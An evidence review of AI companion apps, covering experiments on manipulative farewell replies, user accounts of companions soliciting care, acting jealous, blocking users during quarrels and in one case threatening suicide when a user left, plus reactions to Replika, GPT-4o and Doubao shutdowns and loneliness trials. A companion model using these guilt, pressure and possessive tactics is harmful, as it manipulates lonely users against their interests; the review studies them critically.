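The researchers considered four feelings that might explain why people stayed. A hint of something unsaid could make them curious, a plea could make them feel guilty, and a controlling reply could make them angry enough to answer back. They might also simply enjoy the conversation, which would make it harder to call the reply manipulative.

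After the chat, participants rated how strongly they had felt each of these feelings when Jessie replied. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a reply's effect a particular feeling explains. For curiosity to explain the effect, the reply has to make people more curious, and more curious people have to stay longer.

The "one more thing" line kept people chatting longer and made them send more messages and words, partly by making them curious. Every tactic led people to send more messages and words partly by making them angry, but anger didn't explain any of the effect on time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The emotional neglect line shortened people's stay through its effect on curiosity, perhaps because the chatbot sounded needy and people became less interested in what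 it would say next.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of replies because the researchers randomly assigned only the replies. Participants also rated their feelings after they had finished chatting, so staying to hear the "one more thing" might well have led some participants to remember being curious about it.

Curiosity also seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In a second experiment with the same line, curiosity accounted for six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. In the first experiment, the line added 82 seconds and more than three messages.

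Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers didn't include it among the four feelings, but they read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. Participants answered politely in 43% of these, showed curiosity in 31% and objected in 15%. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later, even after it had role-played grabbing them by the arm. Some of the curiosity may have been politeness too, since it is normal to ask when someone says they have one more thing to tell you, even if you don't care about the answer.

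In 75% of the conversations, participants repeated that they were leaving. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who still intended to leave.

### Whether the tactics need a bond

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the "one more thing" line works better after a longer conversation. Half talked to Jessie for 5 minutes and half for 15. The line kept both groups in the conversation for about the same extra time.

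Five minutes is too short to form much of a bond, so the prospect of losing a relationship can't explain this delay. The result separates two reasons a user may stay for another minute, which would be easy to confuse in an app's usage data: she loves her companion, or it has left a sentence unfinished.

The experiment can't show how a bond changes the effect, because 15 minutes is too short to form much of one. Guilt is the feeling most likely to depend on closeness, and De Freitas and his co-authors had doubted that a single brief chat would produce enough of it to matter. Long-term users do describe guilt. Knox and colleagues cite posts by Replika users about the "guilt and shame" of deleting or neglecting a companion. They also cite reports of companions responding that they are hurt or afraid, which can make the guilt worse. A plea that had little effect in the experiment might therefore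 have a much stronger effect on someone who has come to care for a companion over months of conversation.

### What the tactics cost the company

In a final experiment, 1,137 US adults imagined using a companion app and read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye. They rated the app on 100-point scales. All five manipulative replies seemed more manipulative to participants than a neutral one, but only some made the app less appealing.

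| Companion's reply | Intention to stop using the app | Intention to criticize it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to respond | 60* | 52* |
| Emotional neglect | 70* | 62* |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the neutral reply. Restraint and emotional neglect also made people more inclined to hold the company legally responsible and to think it deserved to be sued.

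The needy reply may work against the company. In the first experiment, "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for an extra 26 seconds but raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70. Replies that appealed to fear of missing out had the largest effect on engagement and no detectable drawback, so a company that tested its replies only on these measures would probably choose them.

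De Freitas's participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the app. His remark in an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at noticing the tactic is therefore slightly too strong. Noticing it can also help. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

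The ratings come from people who only imagined using the app and would lose nothing by leaving it. A user with a two-year relationship might find the same message just as manipulative and stay anyway. The question about stopping use also didn't distinguish between switching to another companion and quitting companions altogether.

### Pressure in longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker studied what happens after people form relationships with AI companions. Their sixteen participants came from seven countries. Ten of the relationships were continuing and six had ended. Besides giving interviews, thirteen participants shared screenshots of their conversations for a diary study. The screenshots show what the companions actually wrote, though participants chose which ones to share.

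Much of the pressure came long before anyone tried to leave. Chen and Hiniker call one form "soliciting care", where a companion expresses needs that only the user can meet. When one woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, the companion repeatedly asked whether she meant it, and she kept swearing that she did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion's reply was about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had wanted comfort but ended up asking the companion what was worrying it.

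A second form, endless coaxing, gives the user no natural place to stop. One man told his companion he felt low, and after some encouragement he said he felt better. The companion then asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to go on sweet-talking him. Participants said their companions ended each turn with a question like this.

Some companions acted possessively. One woman's companion acted so jealous when she mentioned her human boyfriend that she started calling him "my boy best friend". When she traveled to see him, the companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and adding, "I could be better." She disliked this but was still in a relationship with the companion at the time of the study.

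Another woman's companion would act angry and block her during quarrels, and she had to win him back. She quickly used up her daily free messages while they argued, and then had to pay for more. The company therefore earned money from her wish to repair the relationship, whether or not anyone had designed the quarrels for that purpose.

Some companions did not discourage life outside the app. When one user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, but added that she would always have the companion until then. A friend could say the same thing, and whether it is support or pressure depends on what the user does next and how often she hears it.

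### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker call these behaviors relationship-based deceptive patterns. These are interface features that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships", so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The patterns rely on habits that serve people well with friends and partners, such as comforting someone who is upset or making up after a quarrel. An ordinary dark pattern might instead use a countdown timer to make a shopper fear missing a bargain.

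Hiniker, Chen and colleagues had proposed the same definition earlier in 2026, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. They drew on the romance study, on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and on test conversations with Character.AI personas. Besides soliciting care, endless coaxing and baiting users into arguments, their list of deceptive patterns includes isolating users from other people, manufacturing intimacy, excessive validation and gaslighting (making users doubt their own judgment).

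The paper gives an example of soliciting care affecting a user who recognized what was happening. The user's companion kept asking not to be abandoned, often in the middle of a cheerful conversation. The user found this forced and sometimes pressed the button that replaces a reply with a new one, but then felt bad for having "erased or ignored" what the companion said. Pressing the button took a second and had no practical consequences, but it was hard because it felt unkind.

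The definition requires a deceptive pattern to serve the product's interests and not the user's, which is hard to judge because the two can overlap. A follow-up question may help a lonely person talk about something painful while also using up her free messages. Some of the ways of making money that Hiniker and colleagues describe, such as charging for a companion's secrets, are possibilities they did not see a company use. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold onto" users, but they studied users' accounts and chats, which can't show what the designers intended.

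### Delaying a goodbye and preventing a departure

The farewell experiments measured how long people took to end one session. Even if the "one more thing" line worked every night, it would add only about eight hours of use over a year. The effect might fade as users learned that what followed was rarely worth hearing, or repeated pleas might gradually make someone feel responsible for the companion. The experiments tested each person only once, so they can't show whether either would happen.

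Chen and Hiniker's interviews do concern leaving a companion for good, and the outcomes varied. The Replika user had second thoughts after her companion's farewell but still left. The Kindroid user went back, though he blamed his companions' lifelike faces, not anything they said when he tried to leave. When another woman decided to break up with a companion that insulted her and objected to her clothes, it threatened suicide. She was frightened but left, and said she was scared to try an AI relationship again.

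Her companion was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel, which may explain some of its behavior. The pressure did not stop her from leaving, and it seems to have put her off AI relationships in general, including switching to another companion.

Neither study measured how often pressure stops people from quitting. Sixteen volunteers are too few to estimate a rate, and people who left easily may have had less reason to volunteer. Returning to an app isn't evidence of pressure, because users can have other reasons to return. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* found that 45 of 197 Reddit entries reporting symptoms of addiction described failed attempts to cut down. One person reinstalled the app each time they deleted it because chatting was the only thing that relieved their stress.

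A company could measure how pleading affects retention by randomly giving some users a companion that accepts goodbyes and others one that pleads with them, then counting how many in each group still use the app six months later. It would also have to ask those who left whether they had moved to another companion. Judging by how people rated the needy replies, the pleading companion might well lose more users.

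## What happened when companions were changed or shut down

Companies have several times changed or shut down AI companions that many people were using. Users' reactions give some idea of what a person would give up by leaving a companion, although they can't show who would have stayed by choice, since the companies forced these changes on them.

### Replika in 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

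De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured how much Replika users had to lose. They asked 101 people from Reddit communities about Replika to rate eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a close family member, a colleague, an app and a brand. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and how far they could count on it for support, and chose one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. Replika scored higher than everything except the family member, who scored highest on all three measures.

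The paper's abstract says that users feel closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked about "your close friend", not their best friend. Participants also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands. People with such weak ties to others can rank a companion among their closest relationships without feeling as close to it as most people feel to their friends.

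In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that Replika and six other things they used or loved had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favorite brand (47). They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing Replika and their favorite app (around 75 for each). Grief, the relational part of the loss, set Replika apart. The respondents were probably unusually loyal users, since Replika's chief executive helped post the survey in the company's official channels.

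De Freitas and colleagues then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal.

| Posts in Replika communities | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Share mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |

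Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the increase. Mentions of mental health problems rose fivefold but only to 63 posts, while 321 posts mentioned refunds. Software sorted the posts by emotion, and it made mistakes. Two researchers read 100 posts it had labeled sad and found that 65 of the posts explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to users having lost their Replika altogether.

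De Freitas later extended the analysis to 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the negative share of Replika posts rose from 13% to 38% in this version. The daily figures in the earlier paper work out to a rise from 25% to 38%, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how the researchers count. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which do not establish a diagnosis.

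De Freitas and colleagues suggest that removing one feature felt like losing a partner because the companion seemed to have become someone else. In an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, some imagined an update that made their companion cold and rejecting. Their average mourning score was 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined their companion staying the same.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined an update that improved the companion. Some read that the companion now understood language better, while others read that it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

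| Imagined update | Sense that the original companion was gone | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better at language | 46 | 21 |
| In love with over 600 other users | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both changes made the companion more capable, yet they mourned more after either one than after no change. So a user can feel a loss even when a company has improved its product. In these experiments, though, people were guessing how they would feel, and the scenarios described changes they might never have noticed themselves.

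### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users could still talk to ChatGPT throughout, but they lost a familiar way of answering.

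Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analyzed 150 public posts from the first 48 hours, nearly all of them on X. He counted a post as showing attachment if, for example, it described the model as a partner or friend or said that losing it hurt. By this measure, 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English posts did. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found a lower share among English posts, 27% of 1,482 from the first nine days. All the posts in Lai's sample carried the hashtag #keep4o, so most posts did not express a bond with the model even among people campaigning for it.

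Naito attributes the difference between the Japanese and English posts to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships. He may be right, but he did not measure how the posters saw themselves. Nearly a third of the English posts also fell into a leftover category, mostly memes and in-jokes, and some of the people joking may have been upset.

Naito also argues that a company may keep an old model running, despite known safety problems, to avoid losing users who would treat an update as the removal of a friend. The August reversal fits this argument. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, yet users who protested regained GPT-4o for six months. Attached users can therefore prolong a risk for other people as well as for themselves.

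But attachment wasn't the only reason for the reversal. OpenAI said that some users needed more time to move their existing work to the new model, and 13% of Lai's posts expressed a practical dependence on GPT-4o. The second protest failed to stop OpenAI from retiring the model in February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August. Attachment delayed the retirement by half a year and may have influenced newer models. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* reports that OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into them.

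Few of these people wrote about moving to another chatbot. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. (Wu had a language model sort the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200.) One user quoted by Lai wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who thinks this way, no other chatbot can replace the companion, and the only option left is to complain to OpenAI. However, people who have moved on are unlikely to post under a hashtag that asks a company to keep a model.

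### Doubao and Qwen

On July 15, 2026, new Chinese rules on services that encourage emotional dependence took effect. That day, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's largest chatbots, closed their features for creating custom characters. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Qwen's characters disappeared immediately, while Doubao gave users until October 15 to move theirs to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Doubao had more than eight million such characters in May 2024, the latest count available.

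Users who took up the offer to move their characters had to select messages by hand because Doubao had no bulk export, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese feature based on interviews with more than ten users. A graduate student who had talked to the same character for 673 days could not move any of their conversations because another user had created the character. She tried to rebuild it in a different app, but gave up because its replies were incoherent.

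Others did not try to move their companions elsewhere. A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong had told her companion each night that she was finally done with work. She read the closure notice, looked at other users' angry posts and decided against moving him. Her last message, telling him to wait for her to come home, did not go through. A man in the same feature also refused, saying that neither the memories nor the voice could be reproduced. He mailed 500 grams of fresh cow dung to the platform founder's address.

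One woman had modeled her companion on a former boyfriend. The day after the notice, she paid to export 35,000 messages, and within days she had him running elsewhere. In the new version, he had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of his own, but she was happy because her "lover" still existed.

In September, Sixth Tone described a woman surnamed Chen who had also modeled a Doubao companion on a former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create another version on a third platform, but it never felt the same. The two accounts are so similar that they may be about the same person. If so, her relief at having saved him wore off within weeks, and interviewing someone soon after a move may make a replacement look more successful than it is.

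### Grief, repair and endings that users chose

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied why the same update could devastate one user and only annoy another. They collected every post they could from five Reddit communities, of which 307,717 still had text. A language model flagged 86,551 posts that seemed to describe the end or disruption of a bond with a companion. In a check on 500 posts, about 40% of the flagged posts were false alarms, so the true number is probably much lower. The researchers read about 800 of the flagged posts closely, stopping when they found no new patterns.

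People who saw their companion as more human tended to express more intense grief. Those who gave it a personal name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or relative wrote of heartbreak and crying, while those who called it "it" mostly complained about the service. This finding is weaker than it may appear, because the researchers judged both the grief and how human the companion seemed from the same posts. Distress may lead people to describe the companion in more human terms, and a dramatic writer will use strong words for both the companion and the loss.

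People's responses seemed to depend on whether they thought the companion could come back. Those who believed it was gone tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who blamed the company often pictured the companion as intact but trapped behind the new restrictions, and they kept trying to get it out. One user, who wrote "I'm addicted and I can't stop", repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would soon "glitch, and die again".

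Such repair attempts can keep a person using a companion after the relationship has stopped giving much comfort. In terms of the investment model, satisfaction has collapsed, but the user stays committed and keeps spending time and effort in the hope of recovering what was lost. A final shutdown might hurt more at first but be easier to get over than an update that keeps the companion's name and makes it feel like a stranger.

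Fewer posts described endings that users had chosen. The people who wrote them asked for less help and expressed more closure. One user used an ordinary AI assistant to work out strict rules for leaving: no going back to the chat, no last message and no "looking for a replacement character". Another user had realized through a companion that they were transgender, and ended the relationship to live more fully offline. The user wrote that it hurt, but the post was a farewell to the community, not a request for help.

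According to the paper's text, people who chose to leave moved on more readily, but its summary table lists being stuck in attempts at repair as a frequent response to chosen endings too. The married man who chose to uninstall his knight felt empty and broken afterwards.

### Whether imposed losses hurt more

If imposed losses hurt more than chosen ones, the distress after forced endings will overstate how much it hurts to leave by choice. Some of that distress comes from missing the companion, which a user who left by choice would also feel. Some comes from shock, anger at the company and having no chance to say goodbye. One of the Chinese users had been dealing with a death in the family, and when she opened the app to talk about it, she discovered that the service had closed three days earlier. The lack of a proper farewell stayed with her.

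Advance warning seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people felt less loss when they knew an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end than when it stopped suddenly. The difference was greatest among the most attached people. Users who decide to leave always have such warning.

De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with cold companions also tested the effect of letting users restore the original companion. Half the participants read that this was possible.

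| Average mourning score | No option to restore | Option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Coldness raised mourning by about 42 points without the option to restore the companion, and by about 23 with it. Having some control over the outcome may therefore remove much of the pain. But a user who can restore her companion hasn't really lost it, so the experiment can't separate the comfort of having a choice from the comfort of having the companion.

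The posts Lai studied are weak evidence for the opposite. Of those that described the removal of GPT-4o with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also discussed rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Grief was no more common, with 13% using the language of grief, compared with 14% of posts that said little or nothing about a loss of choice. This suggests that being denied a choice makes people angrier but not sadder. However, only 31 posts used such strong words. Everyone in the sample had also lost the model through the same decision, so Lai could compare how people described an imposed loss but couldn't test whether people react differently to a chosen one.

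The greater closure after chosen endings is also hard to interpret, because people who choose to leave are not a random sample of users. Many have already grown less attached, found something better or spent weeks getting used to the idea. The people for whom leaving would be worst are still using their companions, so they are missing from the chosen endings. The main advantage of forced endings as evidence is that they include these people.

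Leaving by choice can also cause pain that a forced ending does not. People who delete a companion have only themselves to blame and may feel that they have abandoned it. They might even find it easier to lose the companion in an update, because they could then blame the company, as many Replika users did.

Sampling is a more certain source of exaggeration. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person would. Wu's 61,846 posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten each. In the Elon University survey, by contrast, only a minority of those who used AI for such purposes said they would miss it a lot. Forced endings are good evidence that losing a companion can hurt badly, but not of how a typical user would feel.

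### How long the distress lasted and what users did next

Nobody seems to have followed the same users from the loss of a companion to their recovery. De Freitas and colleagues report that negative posts about Replika stayed unusually common for nearly a month, but their data stopped at the end of February, 26 days after the removal, so they don't show how long the distress lasted. Even a longer study could not have shown how people would have coped without the feature, because the company restored it on March 24.

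Posts about GPT-4o declined gradually after the February retirement but had not stopped by the end of March. In October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), some users were still campaigning daily. One proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model without the data or methods behind it, which he compared to handing over a finished dish but not the recipe. People can enjoy a cause, and the friends they make through it, long after their grief has eased, so the campaign's length doesn't show how long they grieved. The loss was also only partial, because software developers could still use versions of GPT-4o. The user who made the proposal had held a live video conversation with it two days before publishing.

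In China, the restaurant owner was still distracted a month after the closure. She cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. At night, she read through old conversations until she fell asleep. She had told nobody about the relationship, so the people around her didn't know she had lost anything.

Replika users asked for refunds and looked for ways around the filter. Fortune reports that some people tried to build their own version of GPT-4o using the access OpenAI still gave developers. Chinese users filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites and gave the replacement app bad reviews. When a researcher at Peking University released a free tool for exporting conversations, dozens of people wrote to say they had brought their companions back.

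None of these sources reports how many people gave up companions altogether. A forced ending removes one particular companion without the user choosing to leave, so what users did next would help show whether they were attached to that companion or to companionship in general. A survey of former Doubao users a year after the closure could distinguish the two.

The evidence so far is limited to individual cases. Around the retirement of GPT-4o, Semafor interviewed a 45-year-old mother who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Sixth Tone describes the chatting of Chen, a user in China, as an addiction that made her cling to the boyfriend she had lost. By the time her chatbot was shut down, she valued it more than her real memories of him. The closure meant she didn't need the willpower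 to leave, but she looked for a replacement and said she would gladly pay for the feature if Doubao brought it back.

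## Whether continued companion use harms users

People grieve the loss of good things as well as bad ones, so a user's distress at losing a companion doesn't show that the companion was harming her. If the companion did her good, her attachment was no more worrying than a client's loyalty to a good hairdresser.

### Three kinds of harm

Harmful conduct is harm caused by what the chatbot writes, such as insults or encouragement to self-harm. Emotional dependence becomes harmful when a user copes badly without the chatbot. Displacement occurs when time with the chatbot replaces time with other people. A companion that is always kind can still cause dependence and displacement.

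A user can escape a companion's harmful conduct by switching to a gentler one. But switching does little to stop companion use from displacing other activities, because the new companion can take up the same time. A dependent user may also come to rely on the new companion.

Much of the evidence of harmful conduct comes from individual cases. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is reading court documents about harms chatbots allegedly caused, because researchers rarely get to see private conversations. These documents can show how a conversation escalated, but not how often that happens, since people don't sue over harmless chats. The team suspects that a chatbot's encouragement can gradually strengthen a user's attachment, and that attachment may make people more open to harmful suggestions. If so, attachment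 would increase the harm and make it harder to leave.

Researchers have studied dependence and displacement in much larger groups. They often measure loneliness, the gap between the social contact people want and what they feel they have.

### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companions help. In one of its experiments, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as human, to test whether believing they were talking to a person made a difference. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. People also underestimated how much the companion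 would help.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes another experiment, which compared three chatbots. A deliberately useless one had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most, after 15 minutes. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Because asking about loneliness twice might itself prompt participants to report an improvement, De Freitas and his co-authors ran a final experiment in which they asked only afterwards, and they still found the benefit.

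In the longest experiment, participants talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence review on an app maker's website, reports that 922 people finished and that participants were less lonely after chatting than the control group on four of the seven days. But relief felt right after a conversation may be gone by morning. De Freitas himself wrote in the newspaper To Vima that nobody yet knew whether companions would isolate people from real-world relationships.

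Longer experiments disagree about whether the relief lasts. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved their mood more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

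PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports that people who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months than a comparison group who had access to counseling and attended mental health events. This is the best sign of a lasting benefit from a commercial companion, but it is hard to reconcile with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warm chatbots were no better for users' emotional or social health than cold ones.

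### Why lonely users don't prove that chatbots cause loneliness

In a January 2026 survey by the French research center CRÉDOC (2026), 23% of people under 40 said they had an AI that served as psychological support, a friend or a lover. Such use was associated with distress and loneliness. The AI may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to the AI (reverse causation). More generally, people who choose a companion may already differ from people who don't before they start using it, which researchers call self-selection.

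Suppose 100 of a town's 200 adults are lonely. Companions appeal more to lonely people, so 60 of the lonely adults start using one, compared with 20 of the others. Over the next year, the companions help 10 of the lonely users stop being lonely and harm nobody.

| Invented figures | 80 companion users | 120 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 60 (75%) | 40 (33%) |
| Lonely a year later | 50 (63%) | 40 (33%) |

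A researcher who surveyed the town only at the end would find that users were nearly twice as likely to be lonely as non-users. She might conclude that companions cause loneliness, even though in this town they only reduced it.

Surveying the same people twice would have shown loneliness falling among the companion users. But even repeated surveys can mislead about cause. For example, a slowly failing marriage might lead a man to start talking to a chatbot in May and also make him lonelier by September. Because the chatbot use came first, it could be mistaken for the cause of his loneliness.

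*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. The sample was 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed every survey, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The results therefore cover general assistants as well as companion products.

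The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection | Yes | No detectable effect |

Loneliness predicted chatbot use on both measures, so being lonely probably does lead people to use chatbots. The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier is weaker because it depends on one question. That question may have detected a change that the more stable measure missed, or the result may be a fluke. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They accounted for major events such as breakups, but this would not cover a marriage that was failing and had not yet ended.

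In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said it was intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. If both happen, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other, while the user might still feel that the chatbot is the one thing that helps.

### Asking people to chat every day

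A trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, shows that random assignment removes self-selection only for what the researchers assign. They had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

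The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they chatted. But the expressive voice had led people to chat longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore probably keener on chatting than someone who spoke to the expressive voice for six minutes, so the adjustment compared different kinds of people. Moen reports that in the trial's later results, the assigned conditions made no significant difference.

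Participants chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged nearly 28. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. The longer chats may not have caused these outcomes. The association was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. People who tended to form stronger emotional attachments also tended to be lonelier at the end.

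However, participants chose how much extra time to spend with ChatGPT, and a bad month may have led some of them to talk to it for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was good or bad for people.

A much larger French trial did have a comparison group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Participants chose their own AI tool, and the examples in the researchers' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) are general assistants such as ChatGPT.

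After four weeks, people in the chatting group were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group. They ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, but they rated the conversations as pleasant. Like Carla in the earlier example, a person can enjoy a chatbot every evening without connecting it to how the rest of her life is going.

This is the strongest evidence that talking to a chatbot can cause harm, partly by displacing contact with other people. It is consistent with a smaller experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

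The harm may have been small. Fréget and colleagues planned a trial big enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If people's ratings of life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, that is a drop of 0.12 points, which no one would notice in a friend. A trial this large can detect a decline in every outcome even if all the declines are small. But the researchers compared everyone they had asked to chat, including people who skipped days, with everyone they hadn't, so the effect on those who chatted every day was probably larger than the average.

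The AI may also not be the whole cause. The chatting group had to think about their feelings and worries every day, while the comparison group had no daily task. Writing about their worries in a diary every evening might have made people brood too. Before the trial began, Fréget and colleagues had named rumination as one way the conversations could do harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation that prolongs rumination might leave someone "slightly less inclined to go out". In that case, people would be eating alone because they felt low rather than because the chatbot had replaced a dinner companion.

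De Freitas and his co-authors measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation with a chatbot designed to be empathetic, whereas the French researchers measured it after a month of conversations with whatever tool people had chosen. The results don't contradict each other, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour and also make someone less likely to call a friend.

### People who chose a companion

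Studies of people who already use companions are more likely to include attached users, but their participants are self-selected. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also shared their chats. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but about half described a chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the shared sessions centered on emotional and social support. Surveys that ask only for a main reason will therefore miss many people who use chatbots as companions.

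Users with few close friends and relatives had lower well-being if they used the chatbots intensely, and the association was strongest among those who mainly wanted companionship. Users who confided more in the chatbots also had lower well-being, although confiding in people usually goes with higher well-being. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the research, gives a correlation of −0.47 between well-being and having companionship as the main reason for use. If only 12% of users gave that reason, a correlation this strong would mean their average well-being was almost one and a half standard deviations below that of other users. A gap that big is hard to believe, and the figure may be a regression coefficient, which would imply a much smaller difference.

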